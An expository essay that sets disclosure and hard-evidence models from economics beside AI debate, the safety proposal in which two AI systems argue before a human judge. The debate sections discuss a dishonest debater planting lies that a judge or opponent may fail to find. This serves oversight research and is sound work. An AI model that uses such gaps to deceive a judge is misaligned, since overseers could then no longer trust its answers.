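# Evidence conditions in economics and decomposable arguments in AI debate

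## Two models of a judge who relies on interested parties

Courts, buyers, regulators and employers often have to rely on people who know more than they do about the question being decided and who usually want a particular answer. Economists have studied this situation since about 1980 as a problem of hard evidence, or verifiable disclosure, asking what a decision maker can learn from informed parties who can hide facts but cannot fake them. Since 2018, computer scientists have worked on a related problem called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human who could not check the answer alone. Researchers in both fields look for conditions under which the judge reaches the truth even though the speakers only want to win.

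One small dispute fits both models. A supplier says that most of his 99 deliveries last year arrived on time. Each delivery has a signed note. Alice speaks for the supplier and Bob for the customer. Both have read all 99 notes, and the judge has time to read one.

In the first version, the advocates can only show notes, which nobody can forge. Alice shows a randomly chosen note that records an on-time delivery. This rules out only the possibility that all 99 deliveries were late. She could have shown such a note whether 1 or 99 were on time, so the judge has learnt almost nothing about whether more than 49 were.

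In the second version, the advocates may also make claims, which may be false. Alice gives the judge a list that marks 66 deliveries as on time and 33 as late. If an entry is false, Bob knows which one and asks the judge to read the delivery note for it. Alice loses if the note contradicts her list; otherwise Bob loses. The judge therefore rejects a false list and accepts a true one, while still reading only one note. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, with 99 published papers in place of the delivery notes.

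The *state* is what the judge wants to learn and the others already know, here the full record of which deliveries were late. Economists call it a *type* when it belongs to one party. A *sender* is an informed party who wants a particular decision and speaks to the judge; in AI debate the senders are the debaters. The *judge* is the uninformed party who decides. Economists call the judge a "receiver" or "decision maker", and computer scientists use "verifier". *Hard evidence* is a message that a sender can send only in some states, so sending it proves the state is one of those. An *evidence structure* lists which evidence each sender can present in each state.

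In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, Bull and Watson (2002) distinguish hard evidence from other messages by two features. Whether the evidence exists depends on the state, and its holder chooses whether to present it. In their example, a man may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. If he has the coin, he can show it to the court. If he shows nothing, the court cannot tell whether he found no coin or hid it, because it cannot search every place where the coin might be.

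### Messages and provable events

Economists write evidence structures in two ways, and Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, shows with a pianist that they come to the same thing. A person of type p can play the piano and a person of type n cannot. The first notation lists the messages open to each type:

M(n) = {r}, M(p) = {c, r}.

Here c stands for playing a piece of music, and r for something that a person who cannot play could also do. Only type p can send c, so c proves that the sender is type p.

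The second notation lists the events each type can prove, where an event is a set of types. To get from the first to the second, replace every message by the set of types who could have sent it. The message c becomes {p}. The message r becomes the set of all types, T = {n, p}, which is a way of proving nothing. The result is

E(n) = {T}, E(p) = {{p}, T}.

These lists must meet two requirements. Evidence must be true, so a type can prove only events that contain that type. Evidence must also be consistent, meaning that if any type can prove an event, every type in that event can prove it too. The second requirement follows from the translation, which defines each event as the set of types that can send a given message.

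The event {n} appears in neither list because a pianist could imitate anything a non-player does at the keyboard by playing badly on purpose. A person can therefore prove that she can play, but not that she can't. Bull and Watson's coin has the same asymmetry, as do many real disputes in which one side would have to document the absence of something.

In the delivery case there are 2^99 states, one for each way of marking 99 deliveries as on time or late. If the note for the seventeenth delivery records that it arrived on time, the note proves the event "the seventeenth was on time", which contains exactly half of the states.

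### Unravelling

A judge can often conclude more than the evidence strictly proves, because she can ask why the sender did not show her something better. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. The seller may print something vague on a box, or nothing at all, but he may not print anything false. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven".

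Suppose a product has quality 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and the seller knows which. Assume *complete provability*: he can prove any true statement about the quality. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects, and the seller wants the highest price.

If every seller keeps quiet, the buyer pays 2, the average. A seller of quality 3 can get 3 by proving his quality, so he does. Only sellers of quality 1 and 2 are then silent, and the buyer pays them 1.5. The seller of quality 2 can get 2 by proving his quality, so he does too. The sellers who are still silent all have quality 1, the buyer pays them 1, and no true statement would earn them more. A vague statement doesn't raise the price either. If a seller proves only that his quality is "at least 2", the buyer pays 2, because a seller of quality 3 would have proved 3.

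Economists call this *unravelling*. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, the buyer learns everything. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who has N pieces of data and can report or conceal each one, but not misreport it. As long as the buyer responds sensibly to every possible report, the salesman discloses everything that bears on her purchase.

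The argument relies mainly on the buyer's suspicion and needs little evidence. Lipman notes that it doesn't require complete provability, only that each type can either prove exactly what it is or prove nothing. The seller's preferences matter more. If the price is fixed at 1.5 and the buyer can only accept or refuse, a buyer who hears nothing accepts, because the product is worth 2 on average. The seller of quality 3 makes the sale anyway and has no reason to prove anything, so the unravelling never starts and a third of buyers get quality 1. In another equilibrium, sellers prove their quality and the buyer refuses the bad product, but it is no longer the only outcome the theory predicts. This is a problem for applying the argument to courts, where the decision is so often yes or no.

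### Senders who may have nothing to show

The other weak point, which Milgrom flagged, is his model's assumption that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested making the number of data points random and impossible to verify, and left that idea for others to develop.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a practical puzzle of this sort, which was why company managers are reluctant to release earnings forecasts that would move the share price. In the standard version of his model, as Lipman sets it out, the sender has perfect evidence with probability q and otherwise has none. A sender with evidence can either prove his type or stay silent, while a sender without it can only stay silent. He cannot prove that he has no evidence, just as the non-pianist cannot prove that she doesn't play.

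Silence now has an innocent explanation, and senders with bad news can hide behind it. Write v for the quality and v* for what the buyer pays a silent seller. A seller with evidence discloses only if v is above v*, so v* must satisfy

v* = E[v | the seller has no evidence, or v ≤ v*],

where E stands for the expected value. This equation has exactly one solution. With the three qualities from before and q = 1/2, half of all sellers have no evidence, and their average quality is 2. Another sixth hold proof of quality 1 and suppress it. The average over both groups is

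(1/2 × 2 + 1/6 × 1) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 1.75.

Sellers who can prove quality 2 or 3 still do so, since both qualities sell for more than 1.75. The seller with proof of quality 1 withholds it and collects 0.75 more than his product is worth. A seller of quality 3 without proof also gets 1.75. For other values of q, a silent seller in this example gets (6 − 5q)/(3 − 2q). This price is 1.25 at q = 0.9, and as q approaches 1 it falls to 1 and unravelling returns.

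So the judge needs to know what evidence a sender holds, or at least that he holds some. We have a little data on whether people behave as the model predicts. Lipman describes a 2003 model by Shin in which managers announce each success as soon as they can prove it and never announce a failure, so the share price falls during quiet periods. Shin found that stock prices fit this pattern better than automatic disclosure.

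### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions where a human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. The systems learn by self-play, against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero learnt Go. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

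Irving and colleagues also describe a version for human players, which is close to the second telling of the delivery case. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players may say anything about it, true or false, and each may reveal one pixel, which they cannot fake. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't challenge the claim, he has effectively conceded it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they had only played it informally. The pixel is hard evidence in the economists' sense, and debate needs something like it, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

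Theorists use two conditions from the study of interactive proofs to say when a debate protocol (the rules of a particular debate game) works. Both refer to an *honest strategy*, which the protocol provides for the debater whose side is right. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, a debater who defends it honestly will convince the judge with high probability, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, a debater who attacks it honestly will keep the probability that the judge accepts it low, whatever the opponent does. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calls these two probabilities of acceptance c and s and requires c > 1/2 > s. A judge can widen the gap by repeating the debate and going with the majority. The paper also limits the honest debaters' computing time but not a dishonest opponent's.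 This formalizes the demand that telling the truth be easier than lying.

This is a different kind of guarantee from unravelling. The buyer in Grossman's story has to know what the seller wants and interpret what he leaves out, whereas the judge in a debate follows a fixed rule and doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. The guarantee also holds whether the opponent plays foolishly or plays to win. However, somebody has to design the rule and show that an honest debater can carry out his part.

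### What the senders can prove

The two models come closest in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Their debates have a set of possible worlds, a prior probability for each, and experiments from which the judge learns that the true world lies in a certain set. Lipman calls such a set an event. In their main example, the debaters make claims about single features of the world, and the judge can verify one feature per debate. Kovařík and Carey leave false claims about features out of the analysis because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could test and punish it. This threat makes an unproven claim as good as hard evidence. Economists have similar results, in which one sender's power to refute keeps another truthful.

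But the threat works only if the opponent can find the lie. Kovařík and Carey's debaters see the whole world, as Bob did when he had read all 99 notes. Suppose instead that Bob has read none and can only pick entries from Alice's list at random. Now it matters how she sets out her case. Say that 66 deliveries were punctual. She could list all 66 or just 50 of them, which is already a majority of 99. Both lists are true and establish the claim.

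If Alice's claim is false, at most 49 deliveries were punctual, and both of the same two lists must contain lies. The list of 66 contains at least 17, so a random check finds one with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. The list of 50 may contain only one, which a random check finds with probability 1/50. To have a better than even chance of finding a lie, the judge may have to read three notes for the list of 66 and 26 for the list of 50. If Bob knows where the lies are, one note is enough for either list.

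In the economists' basic models, the modeller specifies what each sender can prove in each state, and a sender who holds a document can show it. In debate, what a debater can establish before the judge depends instead on how he splits the claim into parts and on what he and his opponent can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the honest debater succeed with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, but require that he be able to produce a chain of reasoning that a patient human could check step by step. Li and colleagues add that finding the flawed part of an argument may take far more computation than writing the argument did.

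## Normality and what a single disclosure can prove

A sender who holds several pieces of evidence cannot always show them all. In the delivery dispute, Alice had 99 notes, but the judge had time for only one. An evidence structure is *normal* if, in every state, every sender has a single disclosure that proves as much as all the evidence he could show combined. Informally, this means that presenting evidence takes no time and costs nothing. Lipman describes normality as a common assumption.

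### Two definitions of one condition

Bull and Watson define normality through messages. Write M(t) for the messages open to type t, as before. The structure is normal if every type t has a message m* in M(t) such that, for every type t′,

if m* ∈ M(t′), then M(t) ⊆ M(t′).

In words, any type that can send m* can also send every other message that t can send. Bull and Watson call m* the *maximal evidence* of type t. A type may have more than one such message.

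The older definition comes from Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, and uses provable events. They called it the *full reports condition*. With E(t) for the events that type t can prove, it requires for every t that

⋂ {E : E ∈ E(t)} ∈ E(t).

The intersection on the left is the set of types that would remain possible if t proved everything he can. The condition requires that t can prove, with one disclosure, that his type is in this set.

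The two definitions agree. Let [m] be the set of types who can send m, which is the event that m proves, and let I(t) be the intersection above. A type t′ belongs to every event that t can prove exactly when t′ can send every message in M(t), so I(t) = {t′ : M(t) ⊆ M(t′)}.

Suppose first that t has a message m* of Bull and Watson's kind. Everyone who can send m* can send all of M(t), so [m*] lies inside I(t). I(t) also lies inside [m*], because [m*] is one of the events in the intersection that defines I(t). The two sets are therefore equal, and t proves I(t) by sending m*. Conversely, suppose t can prove I(t) with one disclosure. Then some message m* in M(t) has [m*] = I(t), so anyone who can send m* can send everything in M(t).

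Normality holds whenever senders may show any combination of their documents, since a sender's maximal evidence is then all of his documents. It can also hold when the number of documents they may show is limited. In an example from Bull and Watson, a sender of type X has no documents and a sender of type Y has two but may show only one. Either document proves that he is type Y, so the other would add nothing.

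### An audition with time for one piece

Lipman extends his pianist example to a case where the limit matters. There are now four types of player. Type n cannot play at all, type c plays only classical music, type b plays only blues, and type a plays both. If there is time for only one piece, a classical piece proves the event {c, a} and a blues piece proves {b, a}. Type n can prove only T, which amounts to proving nothing. Type c can prove {c, a} or T, type b can prove {b, a} or T, and type a can prove any one of these three events.

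The intersection of the events type a can prove is {a}, which is not on her list. If she plays a classical piece, she could still be type c, and if she plays blues, she could still be type b. Normality fails only for type a. Type c, for instance, can prove {c, a}, the intersection of all the events on type c's list.

Now allow two pieces. Lipman points out that a modeller can handle several disclosures by rewriting the lists, so that a pair of pieces counts as one message. A player who performs one piece of each kind proves {a}, and type a's list becomes

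E(a) = {{a}, {c, a}, {b, a}, T}.

The other lists stay as they were. The intersection for type a is still {a}, but now she can prove it, so normality holds.

Suppose a club wants to hire only someone who plays both styles, and all four types want the job. The club cannot do this if it hears only one piece of music from each applicant, because whatever piece a plays, either b or c could play it too. Time limits like this are one reason to expect evidence that is not normal. Bull and Watson credit Lipman and Seppi with suggesting that limited time, "such as in a debate", may restrict how many claims a party can prove.

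### What the limit costs the judge

The loss from a disclosure limit depends on how the sender chooses what to show. Lipman explains this with a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, in which a product has N attributes, each high or low, and its value is the number of high ones. The seller can prove whether any attribute is high or low, but he can show only one. The buyer pays the value she expects.

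The model has at least two equilibria. In one, the seller shows a high attribute chosen at random, or a low one if none is high. In another, he goes through the attributes in a fixed order and shows the first high one.

In an example with three attributes, each is independently high or low with equal probability, and is worth 1 if high and 0 if low. If the seller chooses at random which high attribute to show, the buyer learns only that at least one of the three is high. Seven of the eight possible products meet that condition, and their average value is 12/7, or about 1.71. If the seller follows the fixed order and shows the first attribute, the buyer pays 2, made up of 1 for the attribute she has seen and 1/2 for each of the others. If he shows the second, she infers that the first is low and pays 1.50. If he shows the third, she infers that both of the others are low and pays 1. The seller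 has no reason to break the convention, because the buyer pays more when he shows an attribute earlier in the order.

| What the seller shows | What the buyer pays | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| A high attribute picked at random | 1.71, or 0 if there is none | 0.43 |
| The first high attribute in a fixed order | 2, 1.50 or 1, or 0 if there is none | 0.31 |
| All three attributes | The true value | 0 |

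The average price is 1.50 in every row, so sellers as a group gain nothing from the limit. The buyer does lose, and she loses less under the fixed order even though she sees the same kind of proof. But she has to know which convention the seller is using. If she thinks he picks at random but he is following the order, she will pay 1.71 for a product whose only high attribute is the third.

A good convention also helps less as the number of attributes grows. Suppose each of the 99 deliveries was as likely to be on time as late, and Alice shows the first note that records an on-time delivery. It will usually be one of the first two or three notes, and the judge learns nothing about the notes after it. If it is the first of the 99, the probability that most deliveries were on time rises only from 50 to 54 percent.

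### Evidence without a fixed meaning

The meaning of a disclosure can also depend on what the judge wants to do with it. Bull and Watson study a judge who commits in advance to a *mechanism*, a procedure that sets what the senders may report and how she will respond to their reports and evidence. An *outcome rule* lists the decision she wants in each state. A mechanism *implements* the rule if it has an equilibrium that leads to the listed decision in every state.

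Their example has one sender, three states and two pieces of evidence:

M(X) = {Q}, M(Y) = {Q, R}, M(Z) = {R}.

For example, suppose an insurance claimant must upload exactly one document, either a police report (Q) or a shop receipt (R). In state X he has only the police report, and in state Z he has only the receipt. In state Y he has both but can still upload only one. The insurer either pays or refuses, and the claimant wants payment in every state.

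Suppose the insurer wants to pay everyone who went to the police, which means paying in X and Y but not in Z. She has to refuse receipts, or the claimant in state Z would get the money, so the claimant in state Y must upload the police report. If she instead wants to pay everyone who has a receipt, in Y and Z but not in X, she has to refuse police reports, and the claimant in state Y must upload the receipt. Adding a note that says "I have both" doesn't help, because a claimant with only one document could write it too. The claimant therefore can't use the same document to report state Y under both rules.

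If the form accepted two documents at once, the structure would be normal. In state Y the claimant could upload both documents under either rule, and the insurer could always read the pair as a declaration that the state is Y. The insurer could also pay in Y alone, which is impossible with the one-document form. There are eight ways to assign payment or refusal to the three states. Without random decisions, the insurer can implement four of them with the one-document form and five with the two-document form. The other three can't be implemented with either form because they require payment in X or Z but not in Y, and a claimant in Y could get paid by leaving out one document.

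Bull and Watson generalize this with two versions of the *revelation principle*. In the theory without evidence, the principle is that if a judge can implement a rule by any mechanism, he can also do it by asking each party to report his type, with incentives to report honestly. Their *weak revelation result* extends this to hard evidence without any condition on the evidence structure. If some mechanism in which all senders act at once implements a rule, then so does one in which each sender truthfully reports his type and shows some piece of evidence. The piece he shows may depend on the rule.

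The *strong revelation result* is that, under normality, any rule a mechanism can implement can also be implemented with each sender showing his maximal evidence. Given a mechanism that works, we can change it so that type t reports "t" and shows his maximal evidence, m*, and the judge responds exactly as she did to t's old move. Another type who wants to pose as t now needs m*. By normality, anyone who has m* has all of t's evidence, so he could have made t's move in the old mechanism too. Since he had no reason to make that move, he has no reason to pose as t in the new mechanism.

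Normality saves a good deal of work for a judge who designs the procedure, because she can establish once which types can pose as which others and use the answer for every rule she might want. It also means that she loses nothing by having all the senders act at once, which matters when there are two.

### Declarations in place of documents

An earlier approach left documents out altogether. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, let the messages open to a sender depend on his true type and asked when the revelation principle still holds. In the simplest version of their model, which Bull and Watson set out, a sender of type t declares a type and may choose only from a set A(t). The principle holds if and only if these sets satisfy the *nested range condition*:

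if t′ ∈ A(t), then A(t′) ⊆ A(t).

So if one type can pose as a second, and the second can pose as a third, the first must be able to pose as the third as well. A small case shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let sellers have quality 1, 2 or 3, and suppose they can exaggerate by one grade at most:

A(1) = {1, 2}, A(2) = {2, 3}, A(3) = {3}.

Suppose a buyer can only accept or refuse, and she wants to accept only sellers of quality 2 or 3. She can do this by accepting only sellers who declare a 3, but then a seller of quality 2 has to lie. If she also accepted declarations of 2 so that he could be honest, sellers of quality 1 would declare a 2 and be accepted too. So any mechanism that accepts qualities 2 and 3 and refuses quality 1 makes some sellers lie.

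Bull and Watson connect this model to documents. Under normality, suppose a sender can declare type t′ exactly when he holds the maximal evidence of t′, which by definition means he holds all the evidence of t′. If Ann holds all of Ben's evidence and Ben holds all of Carl's, Ann holds all of Carl's, so the nested range condition follows. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, classify nested range as the stronger of the two conditions, because it requires the declaration "I am t" to be the maximal evidence of type t, while under normality another message may be the maximal evidence.

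Forges and Koessler (2003), in *Communication Equilibria with Partially Verifiable Types*, used another version, the *minimal closure condition*. As Bull and Watson explain it, a type who can distinguish himself from each of several other types must have a single way to distinguish himself from all of them at once. The musician who plays both styles fails this condition when she has time for only one piece. She can distinguish herself from type b by playing classical music and from type c by playing blues, but not from both with one piece. Bull and Watson find that, in their terms, the condition is equivalent to normality.

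Since normality gives every type a declaration with a fixed meaning, a modeller might be tempted to drop the documents and keep only the declarations. Bull and Watson show that this can give the wrong answer. In their example there are two types, with

M(X) = {Q, R}, M(Y) = {R, S}.

The structure is normal because X has maximal evidence Q and Y has maximal evidence S. Neither type holds the other's maximal evidence, so in the declaration model neither can lie and the judge can implement any rule.

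Suppose that X is a driver with a driving licence (Q), Y is a nurse with a nursing diploma (S), and both have an identity card (R). An officer wants drivers to drive and nurses to work on the ward, but each would rather have the other's job. She can't assign both correctly, because she has to decide what to do with a recruit who shows only an identity card. If she sends such recruits to the ward, drivers will hide their licences. If she lets them drive, nurses will hide their diplomas.

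The declaration model cannot represent a recruit who shows something that both types could show. Bull and Watson add one more declaration, "nothing", which fixes this when all types share some piece of evidence. The problem also disappears when two or more senders all know the state. If one of them sends a report and evidence that fit no state, the judge can ignore him and rely on the others' reports.

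Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz use almost the same example to ask how much power the judge has over the evidence. If the officer can offer contracts that name both a job and the document that the recruit must bring, she offers no contract for the identity card. Drivers then have to sign up as drivers because they cannot produce a diploma. Without this power, she needs another deterrent, such as giving the job that both types like least to anyone who shows only an identity card.

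### Normal evidence that proves nothing

An evidence structure can be normal even when the judge learns nothing about the truth from it. Suppose that no type can prove anything except the trivial event T, so that E(t) = {T} for every type t. The intersection of the events in E(t) is then T, which t can prove, so the structure is normal.

Dye's sellers are a less extreme example. A seller with evidence has the list {{t}, T}, a seller without it has {T}, and both lists satisfy normality. Yet the seller who could prove his quality was 1 stayed silent and received 1.75. Under normality a sender can show all his evidence in a single disclosure, but he may have very little, and he may prefer to hide it.

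To reach different decisions in two states, the judge needs something that differs between them. In *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023) call this requirement *measurability*, a term they take from a 2012 paper by Ben-Porath and Lipman. An outcome rule f is measurable if f(s) = f(s′) whenever each sender has the same evidence in state s as in state s′. If nobody has any evidence, a measurable rule must give the same decision in every state.

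Banerjee and colleagues assume normal evidence, at least two senders who all know the state, and a judge who can impose fines. They prove that the judge can then implement a rule if and only if it is measurable. Each sender only has to report a state and show one piece of evidence. Their notion of implementation is more demanding than Bull and Watson's because every equilibrium must lead to the right decision, whatever the senders want.

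They illustrate the problem with a government that has to rule on a building project. It wants to allow the project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium, and scrap it if the threat is high. A construction firm wants to build in every case, and an environmental organisation wants to stop the project in every case. Both know the threat level, but they can prove different things:

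| | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm can prove | Nothing | "Not low" | "Not low" or "high" |
| Organisation can prove | Nothing | Nothing | "High" |

Suppose the threat is medium. If the organisation reports "low", the lie is easy to deter because the firm can refute it, and the mechanism then makes the organisation pay the firm a large fine.

A false report of "high" is harder to catch, because nobody has evidence against it. But if the threat were high, both parties could prove it, so the government can fine anyone who reports "high" without proof.

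That leaves the case in which the firm reports "low". Only the firm can refute this, so the government has to get the firm to produce evidence against its own report. It uses a small fine that applies whenever anyone's report lacks support and that shrinks as a sender's evidence becomes more precise. If the organisation reports "medium" and the firm withholds its proof of "not low", the organisation's report lacks support and the firm pays more, so the firm shows its proof. The government then fines the firm because the two reports disagree about what evidence the firm should have. The firm can avoid this fine by reporting "medium" itself.

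This last step relies on normality, because the small fine gives each sender an incentive to show his most precise evidence only if he can show it in a single disclosure. In equilibrium everyone tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. But the result requires strong assumptions, since both parties must know the state and the threat of fines must be credible. Banerjee and colleagues show that the fines can be arbitrarily small if there are three or more senders and the judge can decide partly at random.

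If evidence is not normal, a stricter condition due to Kartik and Tercieux replaces measurability. It requires that, for each state s, either some sender can refute s in the states that call for a different decision, or some sender in s can refute all of those states with a single piece of evidence. The club's goal of hiring only type a fails this condition when there is time for only one piece. Nothing that n, b or c can play rules out type a, and type a cannot rule out all three with one piece. Asking a second musician who knows the truth but has no evidence wouldn't help, as long as everyone has to act at once.

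### Mechanisms that do without normality

The club can do better if it hears the player's claim before it chooses the music. Suppose it wants to pay 100 to someone who plays both styles, 60 to someone who plays one, and nothing to someone who plays neither. If it always asks players who claim both styles for a blues piece, a player who knows only blues (type b) will claim both and collect 100. So the club tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for classical music or blues. A player who knows both styles passes either way. A blues player who claims both passes half the time and can expect 50, so she is better off admitting that she plays only blues and collecting 60. If the club wanted to pay her only 40 for one style, it would also have to impose a fine of more than 20 for failing the test.

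*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) describes how a random request keeps the sender from knowing how the judge will check each possible lie. Under normality, the judge doesn't need to randomize, because she can ask for the sender's maximal evidence and no other request would expose more.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz go further and derive a revelation principle for one sender that holds for any evidence structure. They treat showing evidence as an action rather than a kind of message. Every type can take every action, but a type who shows evidence he does not have incurs a prohibitive penalty. This puts the problem into Roger Myerson's general 1982 framework, so his revelation principle applies.

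In their framework, normality still makes the judge's problem easier, though the principle no longer depends on it. If she can control which evidence the sender shows, normality makes random requests unnecessary. If she can't, random decisions may help her even under normality, because they can discourage a sender from showing the wrong item. Random decisions become unnecessary if there is also one outcome that every type likes least, or if every piece of evidence is also the maximal evidence of some type, as in Dye's model.

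Ben-Porath and colleagues keep normality but adapt it to senders who have to search for evidence and cannot be sure what they will find. In general, their judge needs a seven-stage procedure. The sender reports his type, the judge recommends a search, the sender searches, he reports what he found, the judge asks for one item, the sender shows an item, and the judge decides. They call a structure *simplifiable* if, for every set of items the sender might find, the judge can choose one item to ask for without knowing anyone's preferences. She can then skip the sender's report of his findings and her request, which leaves five stages.

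Normality guarantees this, but it now concerns the sets of items that a sender might find. Each set must contain an item that nobody could hold without also holding the rest of the set. An item can prove the sender's type without meeting this condition. In one of the paper's examples, the first type finds either m₁ alone or both m₁ and m₂, with equal probability, and the second type always finds m₂. Showing m₁ proves that the sender is the first type, but not that he also has m₂. It is therefore not maximal evidence for a sender who found both, and this structure is not simplifiable.

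They also show that a structure can be simplifiable without being normal. Suppose the first type always finds both items, m₁ and m₂, while the second type finds only one, which is m₁ with probability below one half and m₂ otherwise. No single item proves that a sender has both. But the judge can always ask a sender who claims to be the first type for m₁, because an impostor is less likely to have m₁ than m₂.

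## Partial provability and opposed senders

A judge who hears only one sender has to work out what that sender might be hiding. A second sender who knows the same facts and wants the opposite decision can save the judge much of this work. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked when competition between informed parties protects a decision maker who knows little about the subject and is not good at strategic reasoning. They found that competition can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, but that it generally isn't.

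In the earlier example, where the product has quality 1, 2 or 3, a naive buyer pays the average of the qualities that nobody has ruled out, without asking why the seller didn't prove more. A seller whose product has quality 1 proves nothing and receives 2. A seller whose product has quality 2 proves "at least 2" and receives 2.5.

Now suppose a competitor also knows the quality, can prove any true statement, and wants the price to be low. If the quality is 1, he proves it. If the quality is 2 and the seller has proved "at least 2", he proves "at most 2", and the buyer pays 2. The competitor gains by proving the quality whenever the price is too high, and the seller gains by proving it whenever the price is too low, so the buyer pays the right price without knowing what either of them wants or how common each quality is.

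If the second party were another seller of the same product, he would also want a high price, and nobody would correct the buyer. Milgrom and Roberts also find that competition can protect a decision maker who is trying to advance the parties' welfare. A decision that is worse for the parties as a group is worse for at least one of them, and that party has a reason to speak up. They conclude that in other settings the decision maker needs both competition and a good deal of scepticism.

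As Lipman points out, Milgrom and Roberts assume complete provability, meaning the competitor could prove exactly how good the product was. But an opponent can often show only that a particular statement is wrong.

### A lawsuit over damages

Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that senders can reveal everything in equilibrium even when they can prove very little. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, illustrates this with a lawsuit in which the damages could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Both lawyers know the true figure. The plaintiff's lawyer wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant's lawyer wants a low award and can disprove any one false figure. If the damages are 400, he can prove either that they are not 700 or that they are not 399, but he cannot prove that they are 400.

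The judge has reason to listen to the plaintiff's lawyer, because hearing only the defendant's lawyer would leave her unable to tell many cases apart. Suppose she lets the defendant's lawyer disprove two figures. Some pair of disproofs leads her to make the lowest award. He can show that pair in at least 998 of the 1,000 possible cases and will do so whenever he can, so all of these cases look the same to her. Even if she lets him disprove 500 figures, at least 500 cases will look the same.

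She does better with one claim and one disproof. In Lipman's later version of the example, the procedure has three steps:

1. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure.
2. The defendant's lawyer disproves one figure and names a figure of his own.
3. If the defendant's lawyer has disproved the plaintiff's figure, the judge awards the defendant's figure. Otherwise she awards the plaintiff's figure.

Suppose the damages are $400. The plaintiff's lawyer can expect the following:

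| Plaintiff's lawyer names | Best reply for the defendant's lawyer | Award |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | Disprove $700 and name $1 | $1 |
| $400 | None, because he cannot disprove $400 | $400 |
| $300 | Disprove $300 and name $1 | $1 |

The plaintiff's lawyer therefore names $400 and the judge awards it. The defendant's lawyer would name an absurdly low figure if he got the chance, but in equilibrium he never gets it.

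The judge doesn't need to know which lawyer wants which outcome. Suppose the plaintiff's lawyer secretly wanted a low award and the defendant's lawyer a high one. If the plaintiff's lawyer claimed $300, the defendant's lawyer would disprove it and claim $1,000, so the plaintiff's lawyer could again do no better than tell the truth. Lipman notes that the judge doesn't need to know the range of possible figures either.

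The lawyers have to speak in turn. Suppose instead that they make their submissions at the same time, and that the judge has a rule that always leads to the right award. When the damages are $400, the defendant's lawyer must disprove some figure, say $700. Now suppose the judge receives this submission along with the one the plaintiff's lawyer makes when the damages are $800. The damages could be $400, with the plaintiff's lawyer exaggerating, or $800, with the defendant's lawyer pretending that they are $400, which he can do because $700 is false in that case too. The judge must award no more than $400 to deter the plaintiff's lawyer and at least $800 to deter the defendant's, so no such rule exists.

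The evidence in this example is not normal. When the damages are $400, all the disproofs available to the defendant's lawyer would together rule out every other figure, but a single disproof leaves 999 figures. The judge still always learns the truth, so normality is not necessary for revelation. It is not sufficient either, because evidence can be normal when nobody can prove anything.

### Believe unless refuted

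Lipman and Seppi (1995) looked for *robust inference rules*, which lead the judge to a full and correct conclusion even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for such rules to exist. They find that the speakers need surprisingly little evidence if the judge knows that the speakers' preferences conflict, because whenever she is mistaken, at least one of them will want to correct her.

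Lipman later gave a slightly modified version with a sufficient condition. Every debater knows the state, all of them hold the same evidence, and each gets at least one turn. Their preferences conflict in that, for any two conclusions the judge might reach, one debater prefers the first and another prefers the second.

The judge follows a rule called *believe unless refuted*. Each speaker claims that a certain state is true and shows a piece of evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first claim if its evidence meets a *burden of proof*. A later speaker can replace it by showing evidence that refutes it and making a new claim that also meets the burden. When everyone has spoken, the judge believes the last claim she accepted.

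A burden of proof lets the judge reject false claims that nobody can refute. Suppose two former partners disagree about how much their business earned, which could be any multiple of $1,000 from $1,000 to $10,000. Each can prove a lower bound by producing receipts, but neither can prove that there were no further earnings. If the business earned $5,000, nobody can refute a claim that it earned $8,000, since every receipt they hold would also exist if it had earned $8,000. The judge therefore requires anyone who claims $8,000 to prove that the business earned at least that much, which neither partner can do. A partner who claims $3,000 can meet the burden by proving that it earned at least $3,000, but the other partner can refute the claim by proving that it earned at least $5,000.

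In general, write M(s) for the evidence that the debaters have in state s. A debater who claims s must show something from the set

B(s) = {m ∈ M(s) : m ∉ M(s′) for every s′ with M(s′) ⊊ M(s)}.

This is the evidence that rules out every state in which the debaters would have strictly less to show. In the partners' dispute, B(8) contains only the proof of "at least 8". Lipman's condition, *refutability*, requires that for any two different states s and s′,

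if M(s) is not a proper subset of M(s′), then some m in B(s) is not in M(s′).

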